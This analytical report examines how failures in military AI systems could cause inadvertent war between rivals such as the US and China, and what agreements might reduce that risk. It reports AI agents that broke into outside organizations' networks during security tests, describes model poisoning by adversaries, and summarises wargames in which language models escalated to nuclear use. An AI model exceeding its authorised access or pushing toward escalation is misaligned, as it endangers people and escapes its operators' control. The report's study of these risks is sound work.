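# Bilateral arms control and risk reduction for military AI systems

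## Military AI, its failures and the kinds of agreement rivals can make

Bilateral arms control and risk reduction for military AI covers agreements by which two rival states try to keep failures in AI-equipped forces from starting or widening a war. A military AI system is software that learns from data or acts with some autonomy and that armed forces use for warning, intelligence, planning, cyber operations or weapons. Every military has its own reasons to make such software reliable, since a faulty system can kill its own troops or lose it a battle. But its rival uses such software too, and making its own AI safe may not protect a military from failures in its rival's.

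Two states are mutually vulnerable when each can suffer serious harm from failures in the other's systems as well as its own. That harm can come from a stray weapon or from inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict starts or grows although neither government meant it to. Qi (2026), of Peking University, argues in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI’s Military Applications* that neither China nor the United States can deal with such dangers alone, though he expects both to keep competing hard for military advantage from AI.

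### Where armed forces use AI

Intelligence work is the best-documented use. According to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026), the Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to help analysts who were searching drone footage frame by frame for objects that might appear only briefly. In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026, AI tools first screened incoming data and people did the higher-level analysis and verification, according to a named spokesman for US Central Command, the headquarters for operations in the Middle East, quoted in *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations* (Manson, 2026). Warning systems, which detect an incoming or ongoing attack, pose a similar sorting problem but leave much less time to check the results.

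Decision-support systems not only find things but also propose what to do about them. Maven has grown into the Maven Smart System, a platform from the software company Palantir that draws on more than 150 data sources. It scans satellite feeds for possible targets, weighs the forces available and presents a commander with options. In the spring of 2026, users could question the system in ordinary language through Claude, the language model of the AI company Anthropic. Money.bg's *Изкуственият интелект на Anthropic е насочил ударите по над 6000 цели*, a Bulgarian summary of investigations by two US newspapers, reports that about 20 people could do in a few hours what had taken 2,000 analysts weeks. US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war and 13,000 within a month, according to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*.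 The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance, so outsiders cannot tell how many of those strikes began with the software's suggestion.

There is less public evidence about AI in cyber operations. Stokes (2024), in *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People’s Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition*, told a US congressional commission that this use of AI was already "relatively mature" and would probably grow more capable. The best documented Chinese example comes from Georgetown University researchers who read three years of public procurement requests from the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. They found the PLA testing AI for cyber defense, ship tracking, target acquisition and decision support, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*.

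The same documents describe swarms of aerial drones that would identify and track targets and coordinate attacks on them independently. Such drones would be autonomous weapons. The US experts' glossary published by Brookings (2024) follows the Pentagon in defining an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Most military drones fall well short of this. Stokes points out that the lack of a crew reveals little about how much a drone does on its own, and in early 2024 he saw no meaningful AI-enabled autonomy in any of the PLA's lethal weapons.

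Opinions on how far China has come since then diverge sharply. One Taiwan-based analyst, in Defense News' *Outpaced by the US, China's military places selective bets on artificial intelligence* (2026), thought that China may have overtaken the United States in AI for drone swarms. A month earlier, two experts had told Euronews (2026) that no public information showed China integrating AI into its military. The procurement requests make that second view hard to accept in full, but they are evidence of demand and testing, not of swarms deployed in combat units. The direction is clearer in the United States, where Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans on September 30, 2026 for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'*).

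### How these systems fail

A technical failure occurs when a system does something its operators did not intend. Some causes are as old as computing, while others follow from the way AI works. The AI-specific causes need a closer look because a remedy for one of them does little to fix another.

Software that learns from data builds a statistical model of the examples its makers supply. It can be very accurate on new cases that resemble those examples and badly wrong on cases that do not, often with no outward sign that anything has changed. War produces many unfamiliar cases because enemies camouflage their vehicles and jam sensors, and there are few records of combat between major powers to learn from. The Republic of Agora (2025) describes AI as sometimes "remarkably fragile." It notes that people have mostly applied AI in a few fields and still poorly understand what it will mean for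 others, especially war. It adds that the Pentagon did not appear to be developing the tools to assess systematically, let alone predict, how accurate its AI-enabled capabilities are.

Targeting data can also be out of date. A preliminary Pentagon inquiry found that a US cruise missile had probably hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab, killing more than 165 people, most of them schoolgirls. People familiar with the findings told reporters that the strike relied on outdated coordinates, according to Money.bg. This does not show that AI caused the error, and a human planner with the same file could have made the same mistake. But faster targeting gives people fewer chances to notice that a file is old.

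Language models pose a different problem because they can state a falsehood as fluently and confidently as a fact. In the spring of 2026, such an error nearly led armed Americans to board a Chinese ship. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* recounts the CNN investigation that revealed the episode, which one source told CNN "almost started a war." An analyst at US Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The system combined open sources with classified signals intelligence and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components linked to a nuclear weapons program. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it. Boarding teams were getting ready and aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely and discovered the error.

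CNN relied on unnamed sources, the Pentagon did not respond, and the network could not establish what the ship carried or whether the chatbot was a commercial one. Still, four sources agreed that preparations were far advanced. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* reports that officials who know the systems also said the US government has no single standard for checking AI-generated information.

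The ship incident happened both because the chatbot made an error and because people acted on it. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's advice too much, either by following it despite contrary evidence or by failing to look for other evidence. Defense One (2026) describes Wharton research, published in January, in which people using language models spent less and less time checking the results and relied on the model's judgment even when they knew it was wrong. The researchers named this "cognitive surrender." A Princeton paper from February found that a chatbot's flattery gave users false confidence and entrenched their existing biases. Both studied chatbot users in general, so they apply to officers only by analogy, and military training may reduce the effect. But the ship report was easier to believe than an ordinary chatbot reply, because it reached its readers in a format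 they were used to trusting.

Speed makes the bias worse. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. Many teams work at once, so individual officers did not have to decide at that rate, but human checking as a whole has to keep up with it. Critics warned at a Washington hearing in September 2026 that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Former officials similarly told O'Connor that, in the case of Iran, the software largely performed as programmed and the people behind it may have been unable to keep up.

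Chinese writers have the same worry. *The New York Times* reviewed more than 100 studies by Chinese researchers, and *Американският изкуствен интелект може да унищожи китайските ядрени ракети*, a Bulgarian account of that review, mentions warnings that commanders could trust automated assessments too much in a crisis. It also notes that US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, wants AI to improve its decision-making. War on the Rocks (2026) points to research in which some language models, including one from the Chinese company DeepSeek, leaned toward recommending nuclear options in simulated crises. Simulations differ greatly from real command decisions, and no government has said that it would let a chatbot advise on nuclear use. But an officer who defers to such a system would adopt its leanings without choosing them.

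For these reasons, human control requires a person with the authority, information and time to make the decision. Someone who approves whatever appears on a screen may have the authority, but lacks the information and time.

Failures can also arise between systems that each work as designed. Two patrol drones from rival navies, each instructed to stay close to the other and match its speed, could produce a high-speed chase that neither side programmed or ordered. The Brookings glossary, which grew out of a track 2 dialogue (unofficial talks between experts) with Tsinghua University in Beijing, has an entry for the extreme case, in which a technical failure in an AI-powered military asset sets off a technological chain reaction that governments cannot halt quickly, or at all. Qi adds that both militaries embed AI at many points in large networks of people and machines, which makes such interactions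 hard to foresee. This is still the least documented of the failures. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA for *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that there are too few worked-out examples of how an AI mistake might start a war, or widen or prolong a conflict.

Finally, an outsider can compromise a system. Fortune (2024) warned that adversaries could steal or poison the models behind the chatbots that US intelligence agencies had begun to use. An attacker poisons a model by slipping false examples into its training data, so that it errs where the attacker wants it to. Stokes expected better Chinese cyber capabilities to support what he called "adversarial AI," attempts to disrupt an opponent's AI systems. Such an attack is deliberate, but it is still a failure for the operators because their system does something they did not intend. It also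 makes attribution (working out who caused an event and whether anyone ordered it) much harder. A government might truthfully deny having ordered what its drone did, but have no quick way to prove it.

Better testing will not prevent deliberate misuse, because in those cases the system does what its operators want. Carnegie Endowment (2024) considered a crisis in which a fake video shows Chinese security forces arresting Taiwan's president, and several of the PLA procurement requests are explicitly for deepfake technology. Nor will better testing help against a weapon that is dangerous because it works well. Chinese military researchers fear that US AI could help find and strike China's nuclear missiles (Stanciuc, 2026, *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles*), and a more reliable American system would increase that danger for Beijing. Agreements on preventing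 failures therefore cover only part of what each side fears from the other's AI.

### From unilateral steps to limits on weapons

The responses open to a government can be roughly ranked by how much they require of it. The least demanding are unilateral safety measures, which one state takes without any promise from its rival. The main American example is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which requires that autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. It also requires senior officials to review certain weapons before development and again before fielding. China has issued position papers that call for military AI to stay safe, controllable and under human control. These papers state principles and are less specific than the American directive about who must approve what.

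A major advantage of a unilateral measure is that a state can adopt it immediately, but the state can relax it just as quickly, and its rival has little more than its word that anyone follows the rule. Domestic pressure may also push a state to loosen its restrictions. The Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy of January 2026, for example, set out to remove barriers and give about three million military and civilian personnel access to AI.

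Confidence-building measures are voluntary steps, such as notifications or hotlines, that make a rival's conduct easier to interpret without limiting its forces. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, without giving up any warheads. War on the Rocks stresses that such measures often lack verification, a way for one party to check whether the other is keeping an agreement, and that states can easily drop them. In 2023 Russia announced that it would stop sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European confidence-building agreement.

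Rules of conduct require somewhat more. The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement governed how American and Soviet naval forces should behave when they met, but did not limit the size of either fleet. War on the Rocks classifies it as a confidence-building measure, which is reasonable because it bound the parties only lightly. But crews who meet at sea can see whether the other side follows the rules, which provides a modest check even without inspectors. Software may not allow the same check, because its outward behavior can look normal until it fails.

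Arms control is the most ambitious kind of agreement, in which states accept limits on the weapons they hold or on how they use them. It is also the kind that usually needs verification, because a state that gives up a capability wants to know that its rival has done the same. At present it is the hardest kind to reach. New START, the treaty that limited US and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026, and according to War on the Rocks, the great powers have little interest in new treaties of any sort. AI makes arms control harder still because the same software serves civilian and military purposes, cheating is hard to detect, and states do not like to reveal what they can do. Governments are also reluctant to bargain away an advantage whose size they cannot yet estimate.

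Some agreements fit more than one category. A pledge to keep humans in charge of a decision is arms control in form, because it limits how a state may use its weapons, but without verification it works more like a confidence-building measure. The broader term "risk-reduction agreement" covers any accord meant to prevent accidents and misreadings from leading to war, whether or not it limits weapons. The hotline and the Incidents at Sea Agreement are both examples.

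The United States and China are the main case because both have nuclear weapons, both put AI at the center of their military plans, and US intelligence agencies rate China "the most capable competitor" in the field, according to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*. By early December 2026, the two governments had agreed in writing on an AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the texts from both governments. Their 2024 statement on human control over the use of nuclear weapons was still their only written statement about a specific military decision. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also reached a wider understanding in November that humans should take part in any military decision involving AI, but VOA found that no written statement after the talks included it.

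## How a failure in one military's AI endangers the other side

A fault in a military AI system usually hurts its owner first, but it can also endanger a rival in four main ways. The system may stray and hit the other side directly. It may give its owner's commanders false information that leads them to act against the other side. The victim of an accident may mistake it for an attack and strike back. Automated systems on both sides may react to each other faster than people can intervene.

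Armed forces have used AI widely for only a few years, so many of the documented cases involve older machines, human mistakes or civilian software. These cases are still useful evidence because the danger after a failure depends heavily on what the other government sees and how long it has to decide.

### Weapons and software that go astray

On the evening of March 9, 2022, a missile launched from northern India changed course and crossed into Pakistan. It flew more than 100 kilometers over Pakistani territory and came down near the town of Mian Channu. It carried no warhead and killed nobody. According to Pakistan's military, the flight took about seven minutes, including less than four over Pakistan. Two days passed before India's defense ministry said that a technical malfunction during routine maintenance had led to an accidental firing. That August, the Indian Air Force dismissed three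 officers after an inquiry found that they had not followed standard procedures.

AI played no part in the launch, but the case shows how little a country can do about a rival's malfunction, since no safeguard on Pakistan's own missiles could have prevented it. The Pakistani officers tracking the missile also could not be sure that it was unarmed or that no others would follow.

An autonomous weapon could cause a bigger accident than a stray missile. A drone that mistakes fishing boats for warships can go on choosing targets until someone stops it, and every other drone with the same software may make the same mistake. Something similar happened during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when American Patriot air-defense batteries, which can identify and engage targets largely automatically, shot down a British Tornado, killing its two crew members, and ten days later an American F/A-18, killing its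 pilot. Nobody retaliated because the aircraft belonged to friendly forces. RAND, a US research institute, suggests that past cases in which autonomous systems hit friendly or civilian targets may offer insight into how more advanced systems will fail.

Software can also cross borders unintentionally. In the summer of 2026, the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) had broken into the computers of outside organizations during security tests. Neither company had meant its agents to attack those organizations. OpenAI worked out that its agents were probably responsible only after the victim had made the break-in public.

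Those agents belonged to companies, but a military testing similar agents for cyber operations could also lose track of them, and they might enter a network that is part of a rival's air defenses. The rival would find it hard to tell whether the intrusion was meant for spying or to prepare an attack.

### False warnings and false intelligence

Some failures stay inside one country's computers until that country's own forces act on them. Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in a Soviet bunker monitoring the computers that searched satellite data for American missile launches. A siren sounded and the word "Launch" appeared on his screen (World Economic Forum, 2018). The system reported five missiles in all.

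Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm, although he could not be certain. He later explained that he did not expect a real American attack to begin with so few missiles, and that ground radar had not confirmed them. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflecting off high clouds as the flames of rocket engines. The error came at a dangerous time, less than a month after a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner with 269 people on board.

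Petrov caught the machine's error because he knew something about American strategy that the software did not take into account. It is an exaggeration to say that his decision prevented a nuclear war, since he could not have launched anything himself and the officers above him might have reached the same conclusion without him.

This kind of check may get weaker as AI takes over more of the sorting. Defense One quotes a warning that AI can discourage experienced analysts from using the intuition they need to spot rare exceptions. A system that fuses satellite, radar and radio data into one assessment could also leave its operator without a separate source to check it against, such as the radar Petrov had.

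In spring 2026, a chatbot wrongly linked a Chinese ship's cargo to a nuclear weapons program. The resulting false intelligence report went further than the Soviet alarm because forces had begun to move. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN on September 18 in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Many other outlets have repeated CNN's reporting without independently confirming it.

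CNN's sources support some parts of the account better than others. Four people described plans to intercept the ship. According to Report.az's *AI-generated report nearly triggered US operation on Chinese ship* (2026), two of the four said armed personnel were preparing to board, and one of those two, along with another source, said military aircraft were in the air. One person said the report "almost started a war".

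The Pentagon has neither confirmed nor denied the story. An official told The Daily Beast (*Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*) that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports or alleged operational plans, and that it remains committed to rigorous verification. The ship's name and the exact date are not public either. *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino*, in Argentina's Perfil, notes that there is not enough public evidence to determine whether the operation would have led to a clash. A false report written with AI seems fairly likely to have set an interception in motion, but the evidence that the two countries came close to war is much weaker.

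An older case suggests they might have avoided one even if the boarding had gone ahead. In 1993, US intelligence wrongly concluded that a Chinese freighter, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The US Navy followed the ship for weeks, until China agreed to an inspection in a Saudi port. Inspectors found no such chemicals. China was furious but did not respond with force.

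The 1993 accusation, though, went through diplomats, and the inspectors boarded with China's consent. In 2026 the Americans were preparing an armed boarding in the middle of a war, and China had a far stronger navy than in 1993.

If the boarding had happened, Beijing would have had no doubt about who was responsible, because American forces would have acted on American orders. A chatbot's misreading of the evidence would not have made the boarding an accident. False intelligence differs from a stray missile in this respect, because the government at fault cannot say that it never meant to act.

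CNN's sources also gave reasons to expect more such errors. According to Ynet, one of them said the ship episode was not an isolated case, and veteran intelligence officials said AI is adding to the pressure on analysts to produce reports quickly. Replacing commercial chatbots with government ones may not help much. The Daily Beast reports that a former senior official told CNN the government's internal tools are mostly copies of commercial products "wearing lipstick."

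### Accidents that look like attacks

After a strike, a government can often establish within hours whose weapon it was and still be arguing about intent decades later.

On May 7, 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The US government said that its planners had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency but had the wrong location, and that the databases used to check the target were out of date. China's government rejected this explanation, and crowds attacked American diplomatic buildings in several Chinese cities. Nobody disputed that the bombs were American, but many people in China could not believe that the world's most advanced air force had bombed an embassy by mistake, and many still do not.

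AI could make such explanations even harder to believe. As a military's systems gain a reputation for accuracy, its accidents start to look deliberate. To prove that a malfunction was real, a government would probably have to share the system's internal records. It would want to keep those records secret, and its rival might suspect it of editing them. Even complete records might not prove a malfunction, because engineers often cannot explain why a system that learns from data produced a particular output.

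A failure is most dangerous when the other government has to decide on a response before it can find out what happened. In 2022, the Indian missile was in the air for about seven minutes, and India took two days to explain it. Pakistan could wait because the missile did little damage and no others followed. If it had destroyed a radar station during a border crisis, Pakistani commanders would have had only a few minutes to decide whether it was the start of a larger attack, and India might not yet have known what had happened. A hotline shortens the wait only if the government that answers knows what its own system has done.

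More time to investigate does not guarantee the right answer. In February 1898, the American battleship *Maine* exploded in the harbor of Havana, in Spanish-ruled Cuba, and more than 260 of its crew died. A US Navy court of inquiry examined the evidence for over a month and concluded that a mine had destroyed the ship. The United States went to war with Spain in April. In 1976, a study led by Admiral Hyman Rickover found that the explosion had most likely started inside the ship, probably because of a fire in a coal bunker, although experts still disagree. The *Maine* was not the only cause of the war, since the two countries were already in conflict over Spanish rule in Cuba, but the court's finding made peace much harder to defend in the United States.

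### Machines that react to each other

There is no documented case of two automated military systems starting a fight by themselves. The best evidence that this could happen comes from commerce, where programs written by rivals have been reacting to each other for years.

In 2011, the biologist Michael Eisen noticed two booksellers on Amazon offering a textbook about flies for more than a million dollars. Both were evidently using software to set their prices. One program priced the book at 0.9983 times the other seller's price, to be slightly cheaper, while the other set its price at about 1.2706 times the first seller's. Each full round of adjustments therefore raised both prices by almost 27 percent. The book reached $23.7 million before someone stepped in.

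Each program followed a sensible rule, and neither had a bug. The price kept rising because the product of the two programs' multipliers was greater than one. The same arithmetic can apply to two drones or missile batteries. If each side responds with 10 percent more force than it has just faced, every full exchange multiplies the level of force by 1.21, and after ten exchanges it is almost seven times its starting level. Officers could stop this if each exchange took an hour, but not if it took a tenth of a second. The outcome depends on how both systems react, and a military can test its own but can only guess at its rival's rule.

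A larger example is the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Staff of the two federal market regulators found that, at the worst point, high-speed trading programs bought and sold more than 27,000 futures contracts in 14 seconds, largely by passing the same contracts back and forth. An automatic safeguard at the exchange then halted trading in those contracts for five seconds, and their price began to recover soon afterwards.

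Writers on military AI call the equivalent danger a "flash war." *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, summarizes the argument that the speed of autonomous weapons could cause inadvertent escalation. The comparison with markets is fair on speed, but a war would be harder to stop, because an exchange can halt all trading at once and no authority has that power over two hostile militaries. Fighting also has limits that trading lacks, since weapons take time to travel and eventually run out, and most forces today still need a person to approve an attack. Flash wars are therefore more plausible in cyber operations, air defense and encounters between drones than in a large invasion, which takes weeks to prepare.

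### What wargames and simulations have found

Because there are few real cases, researchers have turned to wargames. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, an exploratory RAND study from 2020, drew on a wargame with AI and autonomous systems on the battlefield. The speed of those systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. To show resolve, players also changed how much autonomy their systems had. This is troubling because a government that gives its weapons more autonomy to look determined also gives up some of its ability to stop them.

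RAND's researchers concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding the signals that deterrence depends on, especially signals of de-escalation. A captain who turns a ship away may be offering the other side a way out, but a system that looks only for threats may treat the turn as a tactical maneuver. The researchers also thought that crewed systems might deter better than uncrewed ones. These findings come from exploratory work with a single wargame, so they show that this kind of escalation can happen but not how often it would.

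Later experiments made AI the decision-maker. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had language models run eight fictional countries for 14 turns. Each turn, the models chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to a nuclear strike. The researchers tested five models in a neutral situation, after an invasion and after a cyberattack. All five tended to escalate, sometimes in sudden, hard-to-predict jumps. Nuclear strikes were rare, and the model most prone to violence was a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training. These models are now several generations old, so the results matter mainly as history, but the results led other researchers to ask whether better models would behave differently.

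Some of the same researchers compared models with people. They gave 214 national security experts a simulated crisis between the United States and China in the Taiwan Strait, in which American forces had a new AI weapon. Working in teams, the experts first had to decide how to use the weapon. Their options included letting it fire automatically, using it only for targeting and holding fire unless fired upon. The researchers varied what they told the teams about the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training. The players then learned that the president had put the weapon in fully automatic mode and that it had misfired and caused Chinese casualties. They had to recommend a response, with options ranging from preserving the status quo to invasion.

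Language models that played through the same scenario made choices broadly similar to the experts', but they were more aggressive in some respects and differed on many individual actions. When the researchers told a model that all the players were pacifists, or that all were aggressive sociopaths, its decisions did not change significantly. Real people with such different characters would surely have made different decisions. So a commander who asks a model what a group of advisers would recommend may get a response that reads like a debate but lacks the differences of opinion that make a debate useful.

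In 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London set newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google against one another in 21 simulated nuclear crises. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games. No model surrendered or fully gave in to its opponent. Accidents, in which an action went further than the one the model chose, occurred in 86 percent of the games. One OpenAI model was restrained when a game had no fixed end but escalated much more readily when it faced a deadline. This last result is especially relevant because a real crisis is likely to involve deadlines.

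League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, got very different results. The two analysts, from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, with a long-standing border dispute. The players set their own goals and avoided war. League and Dawson then gave Red some new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players avoided war again. Finally, they told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the game ended in nuclear use.

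This suggests that a model's instructions may matter more than any built-in tendency to escalate. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they say they cannot rule out other explanations. Payne attributes the escalation to the models themselves, while the analysts Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie attribute it to training texts that contain far more about coercion and nuclear deterrence than about calming a crisis. League and Dawson's players also described their moves freely, whereas Payne's chose from a menu, and nobody yet knows how much difference that made. League and Dawson propose to settle the question with a few hundred runs of one model in one scenario, changing only the goals and the way of choosing moves.

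This result is less reassuring than it may seem, because a military staff normally asks for advice on achieving an objective, such as holding an island or breaking a blockade. That is closer to the version of the game that ended in nuclear use. If goals do drive escalation, the risk depends partly on how officers phrase their questions, which a rival cannot see.

None of these games can show how likely a real command system is to escalate. In a real crisis, any AI advice would pass through officers and political leaders who, unlike players in a game, fear for their own lives and countries. League and Dawson point out that wargames also push human players toward action, since people who come to play usually want to do something.

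Repeating a game a thousand times with the same model precisely measures how that model tends to play, but it cannot show whether those tendencies resemble anything outside the game. No two nuclear powers have ever fought a nuclear war with which to compare the results.

Models that seem to be reasoning may also be repeating history. In Napoleonic games run by League and Dawson, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever the situation on the board. A model trained on many accounts of Cold War crises might likewise respond to a new kind of crisis as if it were one of those. The experiments are good evidence that a model's advice can change sharply with its instructions and deadlines, but they are a poor guide to how often such advice would lead to war.

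### How likely is an accidental war?

There is a strong case that people worry too much about accidental war. Governments have been through many accidents, including deadly ones, without going to war over them. The Soviet alarm of 1983, the Belgrade bombing and the Indian missile all ended peacefully. In 2001, an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near the Chinese island of Hainan, killing the Chinese pilot. China held the American crew for 11 days, then released them.

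Leaders sometimes even accept an innocent explanation that turns out to be doubtful. In September 2022, a Russian fighter released a missile near a British surveillance plane over the Black Sea. Britain publicly accepted Russia's explanation that this was a technical malfunction. A year later, the BBC reported that the pilot had fired deliberately after misunderstanding a message from the ground, and that his first missile had missed. Russia's explanation was convenient for British leaders, who evidently had little wish to turn the incident into a war.

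Dan Reiter's *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995) examined 67 wars between states since 1816 and found only three, including the First World War, in which one side struck first mainly because it feared that the other was about to attack. Fear of an imminent attack is common in crises, but governments rarely start wars because of it. War takes lives and money, and a leader who attacks by mistake cannot undo it.

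Nuclear powers have a further reason to wait if they have a second-strike capability, which is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons even after a nuclear attack, for example from submarines that an enemy cannot find. They do not need to respond to a warning within minutes, because their weapons will still be there when they know more. *Artificial intelligence and the future of strategic stability* argues that the effect of AI on stability depends fundamentally on these capabilities, and adds that automation bias may decline as people learn how AI systems fail.

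AI could give leaders more time. If software sorts satellite images in minutes instead of hours, officials can use the time saved to check the results and discuss them. Better sensors may also produce fewer false alarms than the Soviet satellites did in 1983.

These arguments deserve a lot of weight, but they rest on a short record. In *Too Close for Comfort* (2014), a report for the British think tank Chatham House, Patricia Lewis and her co-authors examined 13 cases since 1962 in which they judged that states had come close to using nuclear weapons. None of the 13 led to nuclear use. That makes very high risks unlikely, but it is consistent with either a negligible risk or a disturbing one. If each case had carried a 5 percent chance of nuclear use, the chance of getting through all 13 without it would have been 0.95¹³, or about 51 percent. If each had carried a 20 percent chance, it would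 have been about 5 percent.

The calculation treats the cases as independent and equally dangerous, which they were not, and some may have carried almost no risk. But the lack of a nuclear war so far is weaker evidence of safety than it first appears, and it comes from a period when people did most of the checking that AI now speeds up or replaces.

The optimistic argument is weakest when leaders have little time. Even leaders with good reasons to wait need time to do so, and they had it in most of the accidents that ended well. China had days to decide how to respond to the Belgrade bombing and knew that no further strikes on its territory were coming. Britain had weeks before it spoke publicly about the Russian missile. But the officials who stopped the boarding in 2026 had very little time left.

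Militaries may not use the time that AI saves for checking. In an interview reported by GZERO Media (2026), the journalist Katrina Manson said that the Maven Smart System could process around 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards, and that the ability to cross-check is eroding. The military has used the extra speed to handle more targets, as one would expect in a war. Measures that reserve time for a decision could change that, but militaries would have to follow them despite the same pressure to handle more targets.

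Second-strike forces help only as long as leaders trust them to survive. The Chinese military researchers who fear American AI could help find China's nuclear missiles may be overestimating the technology, since finding a mobile missile launcher once is much easier than tracking all of them at once. But a leader who believes the missiles are exposed has less reason to wait before using them, even if the belief is wrong. A false warning or a stray drone near a missile base would then be far more dangerous than in a calm year.

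Most of the reassuring cases happened outside a crisis. India and Pakistan were not in a military crisis in March 2022, and neither were the United States and China when their planes collided in 2001. A single AI failure between two governments at peace would probably end in angry statements and an inquiry. A failure would be more dangerous during a crisis, when forces are on alert, commanders have switched more systems to automatic, and each side already expects the other to strike.

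## What one military's own safety measures can and cannot reduce

A military that fears such a failure can start with its own systems. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, explained why this is necessary but not sufficient in *Technology Roulette* (2018), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. He was writing for national security officials who wanted the United States to stay ahead of every possible enemy. He understood that goal but thought it was a mistake to assume that being ahead would also make the country safe.

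### Why superiority does not prevent accidents

Deterrence, the main argument for superior weapons, "discourages malevolence, not inadvertence," in Danzig's words. It works on people who are deciding whether to attack, so it cannot stop a launch that nobody decided on.

A technological lead tends to be short. Rivals eventually copied the atomic bomb, satellites and stealth aircraft, as Breaking Defense's *Why A 'Human In The Loop' Can't Control AI* (2018) points out in an interview with Danzig. He expects the states that catch up to have safety standards "less ambitious and less well funded than ours." As more armed forces adopt complex systems, those systems also interact more often, in combinations no designer has tested. Danzig therefore thinks pursuing superiority will increase the risk of accidents, including American ones.

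If part of the danger comes from other countries' technology, American engineering cannot remove that part. Danzig concludes that the United States must help its opponents keep control of their own systems through agreed reporting, shared controls, common contingency plans, norms and treaties. He considers this his most demanding recommendation.

Danzig's point about deterrence is correct, but superiority can still affect what happens after an accident. A weak state may hesitate to strike back at a much stronger one, but it has less reason to wait if it fears losing its missiles. His argument does not show which effect is greater.

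Accidents do not have to increase as technology gets more complex. Airliners contain far more software than they did fifty years ago, and flying in one is much safer. But airlines repeat nearly the same flights millions of times a year, and investigators publish what they learn from crashes, so manufacturers in other countries can use it. Militaries rarely fight major wars and usually hide their failures from one another. Aviation's record therefore supports Danzig's reporting systems and gives little reason to expect military AI to become safe without them.

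Danzig reproduced a checklist that turns some of this into questions for officials. Jason Matheny used it before starting new programs when he was director of IARPA, which funds research for US intelligence agencies. The questions include how soon a major competitor could turn the technology into a weapon, whether the United States would regret having developed it if somebody leaked, stole or copied it, and how foreign intelligence services could misinterpret the program. The last question is unusual for a safety review because it includes a rival's mistake among the program's risks, even if the technology works perfectly.

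### How much a human in the loop can catch

Danzig judged that keeping a "human in the loop" is "of little and declining benefit," although officials often reassure the public that a person will have the final say on any use of lethal force. Most officers now see the battlefield on screens, and the person who approves a strike often gets the evidence from the same computers that recommended it. In a hypothetical scenario from Breaking Defense, a cyber-defense system blames Russia for a North Korean attack on the American power grid, and a person then decides whether to retaliate against the wrong country.

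Danzig's "little" seems too pessimistic. Petrov rejected the false alarm of 1983, and officials stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship in 2026, in both cases after the machine had failed. They had some time to check the machine's output and something to compare it with. Danzig's doubt is much more convincing where people have neither, as when an air-defense crew faces a salvo of incoming missiles.

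The benefit of a human check does not have to keep declining, because an armed force can make the check better or worse through how it trains people and organizes their work. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares two American air-defense systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis. The Army's training and procedures leaned toward trusting the machine, while the Navy's gave more weight to the crew.

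But relying on the crew has its own dangers. In July 1988, the Aegis cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's computers had correctly recorded the plane as climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending toward them. Trusting the computers more might have saved the passengers. A human check is most useful when people and machines make different mistakes and can correct each other. Giving a person the final say does not guarantee that they will.

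Suppose, using invented numbers, that an unchecked system would cause a dangerous failure in 20 percent of years. Reviewers who stop nine out of ten of these failures reduce the figure to 2 percent. If they become complacent and stop only eight out of ten, it rises to 4 percent. The check is still very valuable, but the risk has doubled because of a decline the reviewers might not notice.

### Splitting the risk into parts

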